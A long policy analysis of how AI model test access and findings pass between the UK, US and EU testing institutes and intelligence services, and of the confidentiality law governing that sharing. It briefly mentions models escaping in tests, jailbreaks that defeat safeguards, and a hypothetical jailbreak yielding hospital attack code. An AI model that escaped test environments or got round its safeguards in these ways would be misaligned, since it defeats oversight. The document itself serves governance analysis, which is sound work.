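An incident channel would suit a test in which the model escapes, but not an ordinary test result, because a model that takes over a practice network has harmed nobody. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or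 what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The dialogue has more room for sharing methods. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such practices would be close to the evaluation standards that Thurnherr would share by default, at least among friendly institutes. But giving a rival a detailed account of how to bring out a model's hacking ability would be unwise.

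When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. If the two governments haven't put that principle in writing, an exchange of test results seems a long way off.

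Some Chinese experts want much more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a China-led body whose contributors include Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The report doesn't represent any government's position. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so Triolo's first condition may be hard to meet.

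Much information already passes between China and the West. China can read AISI's published results on American models, and American and British testers needed no permission to examine the Chinese model Kimi K3. A private channel would be most useful for findings that neither side publishes, such as a model's escape that a company has not yet disclosed.

### The plan for a G20 agreement

Burnham wants common principles to cover both rivals. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, from the United States in December 2026, and he hopes that its leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. He proposed four principles:

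- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle about learning of risks is in effect a promise to share findings, though it doesn't specify how soon or in how much detail. The principle about independent experts doesn't specify who they are. Burnham told MPs that they might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Hungary has made a similar proposal in the EU, to require independent evaluators in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. If such evaluators reported to many governments at once, the nationality of the testing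 institute would matter less.

The prospects are uncertain. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Politico's unnamed sources describe a two-stage plan. The first stage would set technical standards, which companies would largely police. The second would be a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed international guardrails. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, yet his own timetable ends then.

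### Whether a summary is good enough

A government that receives only a summary cannot check it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network holds that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, but lists what to share as an open question. Nobody can replicate a test on a model they can't use. Omissions can also mislead. For example, somebody could pass on GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes on Zero Energy without mentioning the set-up error that let it in. Sometimes the developer decides what to leave out. Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

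A government that receives findings without the model cannot repeat the tests, but it can check the same testers' work on a public model. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Japan's institute could rerun the British and American tests of it. Similar results would give the institute some reason to believe those testers about a model it cannot access. This check would catch careless work, but not a tester that was honest about Chinese models and less honest about American ones.

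If governments shared findings instead of models, trust in the tester would partly replace trust in the developer. A public institute has no model to sell, but its government has interests too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a closed meeting in Ottawa feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The article doesn't name them, so their view is hard to weigh, but other governments have little to answer them with because CAISI is silent about its own research.

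Relying on AISI alone would carry a different risk. When the institute missed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, a government that depended on its findings would have missed the model too. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes stop repeating one another's work and nobody catches the mistakes. Small governments could reduce this risk by jointly paying for a second tester, perhaps through the network, but that tester would have to persuade developers to give it access.

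Findings can be sensitive too, but for network attacks the tester could partly solve this by removing the dangerous detail and keeping a useful warning. This is harder for biology. AISI withheld its biology findings on both models it tested with the Americans in 2024, and a foreign health ministry could do little if told only that a model is more capable than the last one. A government may therefore have to choose between trusting an ally's general warning on biology and building its own test team.

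## Whether test access reaches foreign intelligence services

American officials have rarely said in public that they expect British or European testers to hand a model to their countries' spies. When the commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the stated fear was military intelligence in "countries of concern". When the White House asked developers to make British testers wait, it said it wanted to secure American systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cautiously infers that the White House also worries about what allied governments would do with a model. The testing bodies do work with security agencies, though, and some of what they learn would be useful to a spy.

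### What could pass, and how long it would stay useful

| What could pass | Access that makes it possible | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an unreleased model | Questions over an interface, preferably to a reduced-safeguard version | Weeks or months |
| Unknown software flaws | A reduced-safeguard version, and freedom to turn it on real software | Until somebody else finds and repairs the flaw, which can take days or decades |
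| Knowledge of how safeguards fail | Questions to the ordinary version; more with a view of the filters | Days or weeks if the tester reports the gap, longer if not |
| Trade secrets | Hidden reasoning, internal documents, source code | Perhaps a year |
| Weights | The weights | The copy is permanent, but better models overtake it |

Early use of a model gives an intelligence service less of a lead than the secrecy around Mythos might suggest. Within weeks of Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI had a model that AISI scored slightly higher on expert-level hacking tasks, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*. The best models that anyone can download are less than a year behind the leaders, according to an estimate in Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. But a service could use even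 a few weeks of access to break into networks, and it could remain in them after that access ended.

Unknown software flaws can last for years. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. An intelligence service that kept such a flaw secret could use it until somebody else found it. Defenders find flaws sooner once they have the same model. Mythos identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in a month for the organisations in Project Glasswing. The British government has also cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, the AI minister said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A secret flaw is therefore most useful in the weeks before release. To find one, a tester would have to point the model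 at real software, because AISI's practice networks would not reveal any.

Weaknesses in encryption would interest intelligence agencies even more. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but it and other US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. US officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software that can break some encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes the concern that foreign services are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it one day. An agency that learned such a method from a test could use it on years of stored messages, which a later switch to stronger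 encryption would not protect. There is no public sign that any tester has received these methods.

A tester needs very little access to learn how a model's safeguards fail, and can do it by sending questions to the ordinary version. An intelligence service could use that knowledge to get a released model to do forbidden work, through an account in a front company's name. Developers can close such gaps fairly quickly when somebody reports them. In June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a filter against the technique Amazon had found, but a tester who kept the technique secret could have gone on using it.

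Trade secrets are more useful to a country's AI companies than to its spies. OpenAI gave AISI internal policy guidance and prototypes of its safeguards, but Britain has no large developer of its own to use them, since Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. France has Mistral, so the worry that secrets will reach a local competitor is greater for the EU.

An intelligence service with a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema points out, and the developer would never see the service's questions. There is no public record of a foreign tester receiving the weights of an unreleased American model.

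### What Five Eyes members share by default

The agreements under which the Five Eyes countries exchange intelligence only partly support the idea that a secret that reaches one of them reaches all five. People tend to assume this because the exchange is so routine.

The main agreement is UKUSA, on signals intelligence, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) says that they later extended it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that it was still the foundation of their cooperation in 2010. The current text is secret, but NSA has declassified a revision that its officials and those of Britain's GCHQ had informally agreed by October 1956. The revision is in *Amendment to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file that opens with a note from 1955.

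Under the 1956 text, each side gives the other the results of its work on foreign communications, from interception to codebreaking and translation. The exchange is "unrestricted", and a party can leave something out only if the other agrees. A party may withhold methods and techniques without the other's agreement, but it must tell the other side and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. An appendix commits both sides to supply raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material without being asked.

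The agreement is hard to apply to an AI test because it governs communications intelligence, meaning what the agencies learn by intercepting and studying foreign communications. A model's score on a simulated attack is not communications intelligence. A cover letter from 1956 describes the agreement as committing both countries as a whole, so AISI could not simply claim to be outside it, but no clause would oblige the institute to hand over a company's model. The closest provision concerns "collateral material", meaning anything else that helps with interception or codebreaking. The two agencies exchange it where it is useful for technical purposes and does not harm national interests, which leaves each of them much discretion.

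The position changes if GCHQ learns something from a test and uses it. A new way of breaking an encryption standard would be a codebreaking method, so under the 1956 terms GCHQ would have to share it with the NSA or admit to withholding it. American officials who fear that a test at AISI will help GCHQ should therefore expect the NSA to get some of the benefit. The other three Five Eyes members might get it too, because all five exchange signals intelligence, methods and techniques by default, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The organisation had sued the NSA and other US agencies for the documents, but had not seen the current agreement.

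The members can afford to share so much because of originator control, also called the third-party rule: whoever receives intelligence may pass it on only with the consent of the service that supplied it. Privacy International obtained a General Security Agreement of 1961 between Britain and the United States that contains a version of this. The government that receives information promises four things:

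- It will not release the information to a third government without approval.
- It will protect the information about as well as the sender does.
- It will use the information only for the purpose given.
- It will respect private rights in the information, such as patents and trade secrets.

The agreement's promise about trade secrets applies only to information that one government has classified and passed to the other through official channels. It doesn't cover a model that a developer lets AISI test, because the developer isn't a government and normally nobody has classified the model. American rules are similarly limited. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, allows officials to put the originator-control marking only on classified national intelligence. A company therefore cannot invoke originator control,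 and has to rely on its own agreement with the tester and on the laws of the tester's country.

If CAISI tested a model, classified the results and gave them to AISI, Britain would need American consent before passing them to Australia, and could use them only for the agreed purpose. A company's secrets might therefore be safer from British intelligence services if the American government gave them to Britain than if the company did so itself. But only the American government could refuse consent, and it could release the information over the company's objections.

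Originator control also does little to restrict sharing inside an agency. Under the American guidance, an agency that receives marked intelligence may share it among its own staff without the originator's permission, but needs that permission to use it in an operation or investigation. If GCHQ follows a similar practice, the marking alone would not stop its defensive side from passing what it receives to its hackers.

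### The links between testers and intelligence agencies

The links between testers and intelligence services are best documented in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, helped with the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test and used the results. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director of the institute, had previously been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the institute. It also says that some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community, and that it informs allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks.

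Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a pilot in which the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), AISI and the government's cyber coordination centre used frontier models to search public government code for weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the coordination centre's events of this kind found more than 400 flaws, which the government then fixed. The work is defensive, but it shows that GCHQ and AISI staff already look for flaws together.

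The most direct report that test access has reached an intelligence agency is one sentence in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), which says that the NSA's counterparts in Britain "have said they have access to the model" through AISI. The sentence doesn't name these counterparts. They might be the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, for which access would be unsurprising, or GCHQ more broadly. "Access" might mean an account on the model, joint sessions with AISI's testers or only a copy of the results. Axios reports no misuse. It is documented that the National Cyber Security Centre helps with AISI's tests and sees their results, but any claim that GCHQ's hackers have used a test model against a foreign network is a guess.

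In the United States, the NSA helped with the o1 tests of 2024 and decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers. It also uses such models itself. Two unnamed sources told Axios in April that the agency was using Mythos, though it was unclear for what. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, summarising a New York Times report, says the NSA was using it to look for flaws in the US government's own software. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports for the Associated Press that an unnamed official confirmed one such exercise in June. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems, and it identified flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems",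 attributing this to the head of the NSA. But the official said that finding the flaws so quickly did not mean the model could exploit them as quickly.

Other reports describe the NSA using Mythos for attacks. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, relays this claim and reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Semafor also relays the hacking claim. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed it on record. If true, it is the clearest evidence that an intelligence service wants these models for offence. But on these accounts the NSA got Mythos from Anthropic, not through CAISI's tests, and it serves the developer's home government. A European could fairly answer American warnings about foreign spies by noting that the only intelligence service reported to have attacked anybody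 with Mythos is American.

The EU's position differs because ENISA isn't an intelligence agency, but it serves 27 member states, none of which belongs to Five Eyes. Techzine, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence. Anthropic allows members to share what they find with security teams, regulators and others outside the programme. That is sensible, since organisations such as hospitals need to know about flaws in their software. But some national cybersecurity bodies in Europe belong to intelligence services, as Spain's National Cryptologic Centre does. Details of a flaw could therefore pass from ENISA to an intelligence service without breaking the programme's rules. No one has reported this happening.

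There is no public case of a foreign tester passing a model, a flaw or a company secret to an intelligence service for use against someone, and the recorded harm from AISI's own testing was accidental. This offers limited reassurance, because models that can carry out a whole network attack have existed only since the spring of 2026, and spy agencies don't announce their methods. Edward Snowden's leaks, for example, revealed the NSA's mass surveillance only years after it began.

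### How much test access adds

One reply to the fear is that a close ally would get the same information anyway, which is at least half right for Britain. The NSA and GCHQ share methods by default, and British agencies can also approach developers directly. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes Cyber Shield, a planned national defence system in which some AI agents attack and others defend. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, has invited frontier developers to become partners. If one accepts, the centre will be working with its models regardless of what happens at AISI.

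The reply is aimed at the American government, but developers may have their own objections. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, so it could reasonably object if a British agency used a test copy for something similar, whether or not the American government objected. The reply also doesn't help the EU, which has no comparable agreement with the NSA.

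Another reply is that a security agency has to know about a dangerous flaw to get it repaired. If AISI discovered that a model could break into the software that runs water companies, it would be irresponsible not to tell the National Cyber Security Centre. But the Centre is part of GCHQ, where other staff would like to use the flaw abroad. GCHQ has published an outline of how it handles this conflict. Its default is to tell the software's maker, but it decides case by case when to keep a flaw secret. The American government has a similar process. Outsiders can't see how often either government keeps a flaw secret.

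Supporters of foreign testing can also argue that a hostile state able to steal a model's weights does not need a tester's access. This argument became much stronger in December 2026. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, had sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and proposed five matching levels of security. In one of its examples, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance.

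On 4 December the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level three. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah. Level three is meant to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders, according to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, made the same assessment on the record. She called level three "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor" such as China, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop the most sophisticated state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached that standard.

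Theft may already have happened on a smaller scale. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who advise the US government on AI security, say officials and data-centre operators told them about an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. They did not name the company or say whether the thieves got any model weights.

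If China can steal a model's weights from the developer, it gains little by planting an agent at AISI to ask the model questions. But this reasoning applies only to hostile states. Britain is unlikely to steal weights from Anthropic, so test access could give GCHQ something it would otherwise have to ask for. A tester's defences also matter even if the developer's are weak, because the tester may hold working attack code, successful jailbreaks and the passwords to a version with reduced safeguards. A Chinese service might find a small public agency easier to break into than OpenAI.

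The comparison will also weaken if the developers improve their security. RAND thinks a company could put in place the 262 controls RAND sets out for level three within six to 12 months. Stopping the strongest states would take longer, because some of the measures RAND proposed in 2024 were not yet feasible. Rosen says that isolating systems and restricting staff could also slow the companies' research. For the next year or two, then, better security at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably do more to keep their models from Chinese intelligence than shutting out allied testers.

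### Rules and audits that would settle the matter

Governments could resolve much of this uncertainty by disclosing more. AISI could publish a rule on who in the British government may use a model a developer has supplied for testing and for what purposes, and on what happens to any flaws found. The American guidance on originator control is a useful precedent because it requires recipients to get the originator's permission before acting on intelligence. A testing agreement could give the developer the same right to refuse, so that the National Cyber Security Centre could warn a hospital about a flaw but GCHQ could not use it in an operation.

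The need for secrecy is a poor excuse for having no published rule. Britain has published arrangements for how its spy agencies may send bulk personal datasets (large collections of information about individuals) to other countries. Under the UK government's *Bulk personal dataset BPD overseas sharing handling arrangements*, the agencies must make sure that the recipient has safeguards for storing the data and limits on passing it on, although these need not match their own. No equivalent for test access to AI models appears to be public.

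Somebody would also have to check that officials followed the rule. In Britain the natural candidate is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which already oversees the spy agencies. It belongs to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, so it could compare findings with the watchdogs of the other four countries. According to Privacy International, governments have sometimes read the third-party rule as barring such watchdogs from seeing intelligence that came from abroad. This should not be a problem for a model that came directly from a company, since the company could agree to the inspection. An audit would be harder in the EU, where national security remains the responsibility of the member states. An EU auditor could probably establish which national agencies received a finding from ENISA, but not what they did with it.

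The auditors would need a list of everyone who had an account on the model, records of what they asked it to do, and the names of staff on loan from intelligence agencies. They could not detect what officials told each other in private conversation, but they could quickly find out what British agencies meant when they said that they had access to Mythos through AISI. If the accounts belonged to National Cyber Security Centre staff who were checking government code, the fear about Britain would have little support. If any belonged to GCHQ's hackers, developers would have good reason to withhold reduced-safeguard versions until AISI could show that it had closed those accounts.

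## Whether legal promises of confidentiality hold across borders

A developer can't see who inside a foreign government reads a tester's results, so it has to rely on legal promises of secrecy. The tester can promise secrecy in a contract, and its government may add memoranda with other governments, criminal laws against leaking, and agreements on classified information. These cover different people and different kinds of information, so one may protect a secret that the others don't.

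### How a developer gets a promise

The most useful promise of confidentiality is a contract between the developer and the testing body. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through "bespoke contracts with terms rarely visible to the public". These contracts usually protect secrecy through a non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient promises to use what it learns only for a stated purpose and not to pass it on.

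Confidentiality agreements normally make exceptions for information that is already public, that the recipient worked out independently, or that a law or court requires the recipient to disclose. When the tester is a foreign government, its own country's law can require disclosure, and the government may be able to change that law. The tester also works out the test results itself, using the developer's model. Unless the two sides have agreed that results count as confidential, they could easily disagree about whether the agreement covers them.

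The memoranda Britain has published with developers are much weaker than contracts. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google offers AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and more exchange of technical information for 36 months. The document is "voluntary, not legally binding". It has a clause on personal data but none on trade secrets, and it doesn't limit whom AISI may tell. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is shorter and also voluntary.

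Both memoranda leave binding agreements untouched, so the parties can also sign a stricter contract. OpenAI and AISI probably have one, since OpenAI is unlikely to have shared prototypes of its safeguards without it. Outsiders have had little success in finding out whether such contracts exist. The UK government refused a freedom-of-information request for every current and former agreement with 14 organisations, including Anthropic, because answering it would cost more than the legal limit.

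The Google memorandum names the British party as the technology secretary "acting on behalf of the Crown". In law, the central departments and GCHQ belong to the Crown. If a binding contract used the same wording, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, would arguably belong to the same party to it. AISI could then pass a finding to the centre without disclosing it to an outsider, unless the contract lists who may see it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would count as an outsider because it is a separate body. A transcript published by UK Parliament records that AISI often speaks to Ofcom's staff, but it doesn't show that they discuss companies' secrets.

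Agreements on classified information protect secrets best, but neither the British–American agreement of 1961 nor the EU–US agreement of 2007 covers what a company gives AISI or ENISA directly.

### What the US–UK memorandum allows

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum on AI safety that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024. The two institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluation, explore exchanges of staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which would need no confidential access. They also intend to share information about all their work, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

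The American announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, is less cautious. It describes the two countries as sharing vital information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, and doesn't mention contracts. The British wording matters more to a developer, because it means the memorandum doesn't cancel promises either institute has already made.

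The summary doesn't specify whose contracts count, but the natural reading is those of the institute that sends the information. What CAISI may receive from AISI then depends on what AISI promised the developer:

- If the contract names CAISI as a permitted recipient, AISI may send what the contract covers.
- If it forbids disclosure without consent, AISI has to ask the developer first.
- If it has an ordinary secrecy clause and doesn't mention partners, CAISI is an outsider and AISI needs consent to pass on the developer's own information. AISI could argue that its test results are its own.
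- If there is only a non-binding memorandum, the word "contracts" gives the developer nothing, and it has to rely on the general law of confidence.

The same analysis applies to information passing from the US to the UK, except that the American agreements may not have been binding. NIST describes the memorandum it signed with each company in August 2024 as the framework for receiving the company's models. If those memoranda were not binding, they were not contracts, and only American law would limit what the US institute could send to the UK. A developer that negotiates strict terms with AISI and loose ones with CAISI may therefore find that CAISI shares information the developer had withheld from AISI.

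The institute that receives the information is not a party to the developer's contract with the sender. English law gives some protection, because anyone who receives information knowing it is confidential normally owes a duty of confidence too. But it is safer for the sender to attach written conditions.

Early practice suggests that developers consented to governments sharing their test results. Anthropic reported that AISI had passed its 2024 results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the American institute. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the two companies' later work with both institutes as voluntary. A developer that agrees to joint work has largely agreed to let the institutes share results.

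It is harder to tell what the agreements allow now. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new versions may no longer include the "close collaboration" with the British that the first versions envisaged. The two institutes still cooperate, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows, but that model's weights are public, so they needed nobody's consent to test it.

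The memorandum also anticipates similar partnerships with other countries, and Britain has since made several. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) provides for sharing information on emerging AI capabilities and risks with an Australian institute that was still being set up. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. They plan to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* followed in November and covers knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two countries are to cooperate on cybersecurity through their cybersecurity agencies.

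None of these documents overrides a binding contract. But if a developer agreed to let AISI share findings with "partner governments", that term now covers more governments than when the developer signed, including Norway, which is outside Five Eyes.

### Secrecy law in Britain, the United States and the EU

The contracts are backed by laws that punish officials who leak. The US Trade Secrets Act is the most relevant to developers. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure.

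Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 protects state information in categories such as intelligence, defence and international relations, but has no separate category for developers' trade secrets. A leaked jailbreak or piece of attack code might still be covered, because the act also protects information whose disclosure is likely to lead to a crime. The act protects confidential information obtained from another state too, so an official faces more legal risk for leaking a finding that CAISI supplied in confidence than for leaking the same finding supplied by the developer. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to pass on a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign power.

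Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU officials to keep professional secrets, including information about companies, even after they leave office. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

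| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public requests for documents | Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information given in confidence (section 41), commercial interests (43), national security (24), and anything from or about GCHQ (23) | Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information obtained from a person, and classified information | Regulation 1049/2001 protects public security, and also commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure |
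| Penalty for an official who leaks | Up to 2 years in prison under the 1989 act; up to 14 for a trade secret passed to benefit a foreign power | Up to 1 year in prison, a fine, and loss of the job | Discipline up to dismissal; any criminal penalty comes from national law |
| Outside contractors | The 1989 act covers government contractors, for the same categories of information | The Trade Secrets Act omits most contractors, so their contracts have to bind them | Article 78 covers anyone involved in applying the AI Act |
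| Courts | Can order disclosure; ministers may claim public interest immunity | Can order disclosure, often under a protective order; the government may claim the state secrets privilege | The Court of Justice can require EU institutions to produce documents |
| Legislature | Committees may send for papers, but in practice cannot force a minister to supply them without a vote of the House | Exemptions from public requests give no authority to withhold from Congress | Parliament can receive confidential information under a 2010 agreement with the Commission |
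| Passing secrets to other governments | Depends on contract and the law of confidence, with a wide exception for the intelligence services | Lawful only if some law authorises it or the company agrees | Article 78 allows it under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |
| The company's remedy | Damages or a declaration of its rights, but no injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim | Court review of a planned disclosure; damages for breach of contract | Damages from the EU's courts |

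The differences in prison terms matter less than they seem to, because these offences all concern disclosure without authority. A British official who sends a finding to another agency as part of the job commits no offence under the 1989 act, and the American act also exempts disclosures that the law authorises. The criminal law therefore protects a developer fairly well against a disloyal or bribed employee, but hardly at all against a government that decides to use what its testers have learned.

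In freedom of information law, Britain's section 41 and the American exemption for commercial information both cover only what an agency obtained from somebody else. They may not protect a score that AISI or CAISI produced in its own test, unless releasing it would reveal something the developer supplied. To withhold an unprotected score, officials would have to use another exemption, such as Britain's section 43, which requires them to weigh the public interest.

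Article 78 does not prevent European authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings across borders. This is sensible because a national cybersecurity agency needs to hear about a dangerous model, but the authorities themselves decide what a warning needs to contain.

Article 78 may not apply to ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because ENISA runs them with the developers' agreement and not under the AI Act. Under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, ENISA has to keep information from third parties if someone has made a "reasoned request" for confidential treatment. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have been wise to make one in writing, listing what they regard as secret. If the Commission used its Article 92 powers to compel access, the Article 78 duty of confidentiality would apply without a request.

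### Following a dangerous finding out of AISI

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased American model and finds a jailbreak that gets the model to write working code for attacking hospital record systems. AISI would tell the developer first. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in February 2026 that the institute "actively works with labs to improve safeguards when vulnerabilities have been identified", according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Whether anyone else hears about the jailbreak depends on who they are, because different rules apply to each recipient.

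No British secrecy law stops AISI from sharing its findings with CAISI, its American counterpart, as part of its official work, so whether it can do so depends on its contract with the developer. If the contract requires the developer's consent, the developer may have a good reason to refuse. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 followed a similar finding by Amazon's researchers. A developer might therefore want a British promise of secrecy partly to keep unfavorable findings from its own government.

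AISI could send the finding anyway and argue that the public interest justified it, a defence that English courts sometimes accept. In 1984 the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish a manufacturer's confidential documents because they cast doubt on a breathalyser that the police used to convict drivers. Telling a government testing office about a threat to hospitals looks easier to defend than telling a newspaper, especially if the developer had been slow to act. Once CAISI had the finding, the Trade Secrets Act would deter its staff from leaking it, but would probably not stop them from sharing it with other federal agencies for official purposes.

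Almost nothing prevents AISI from sharing a finding with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help the service do its job. Such a disclosure does not breach any duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure "however imposed", which appears wide enough to cover a clause in a contract. Protecting British computer systems is one of GCHQ's functions, so AISI could pass on the whole finding, including the attack code, even if it had promised the developer not to.

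The same section lets GCHQ use information obtained for one of its functions in any of its others. A finding shared so that the centre could warn hospitals may therefore lawfully reach the staff who break into foreign networks, as American critics fear. It would not necessarily reach them, because GCHQ has its own procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

GCHQ may also pass the information on for the proper discharge of its functions, and it exchanges technical material with the NSA by default. The jailbreak could therefore pass from AISI to the NSA through GCHQ even when the contract forbids AISI to send it to CAISI. Nothing on the public record shows that this has happened, but the possibility means that a contract blocking only the direct route gives less protection than it appears to.

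Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government, may ask for papers and witnesses, but in practice ministers decide what to give them. In January 2026 Narayan refused to list the models that AISI had tested, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Disclosure has been uneven, however. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September AISI wrote to a committee about what Anthropic had said about who had access to Mythos 5.1, and the letter was later made public (The Indian Express).

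Committees complain that they get too little from AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, protested to AISI's director that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during a parliamentary recess.

Committees tend to publish what they receive. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, told Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that she intended to publish his reply. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), on frontier models, appeared on Parliament's website about seven weeks after the centre wrote it. AISI would therefore probably tell a committee that it had found a serious weakness and that the developer was fixing it, without describing the jailbreak.

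A parliamentary committee that learned more could publish it with little legal risk. Nobody can sue over what a witness or an MP says in parliamentary proceedings, even if it breaches a contract. In 2018 a Commons committee made the founder of an American app company hand over internal Facebook documents while he was visiting London. A Californian court had sealed the documents, but the committee published them. Getting documents from a minister would be harder than getting them from a private person within the committee's reach, but the episode shows that an American secrecy order may not stop Parliament from publishing.

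Anybody in the world can send a freedom-of-information request to the Cabinet Office, which now includes the AI Security Institute, but this is the least promising way to get the finding. Officials could refuse by citing commercial harm and national security. If the National Cyber Security Centre had handled the document, they could refuse under section 23 without weighing the public interest.

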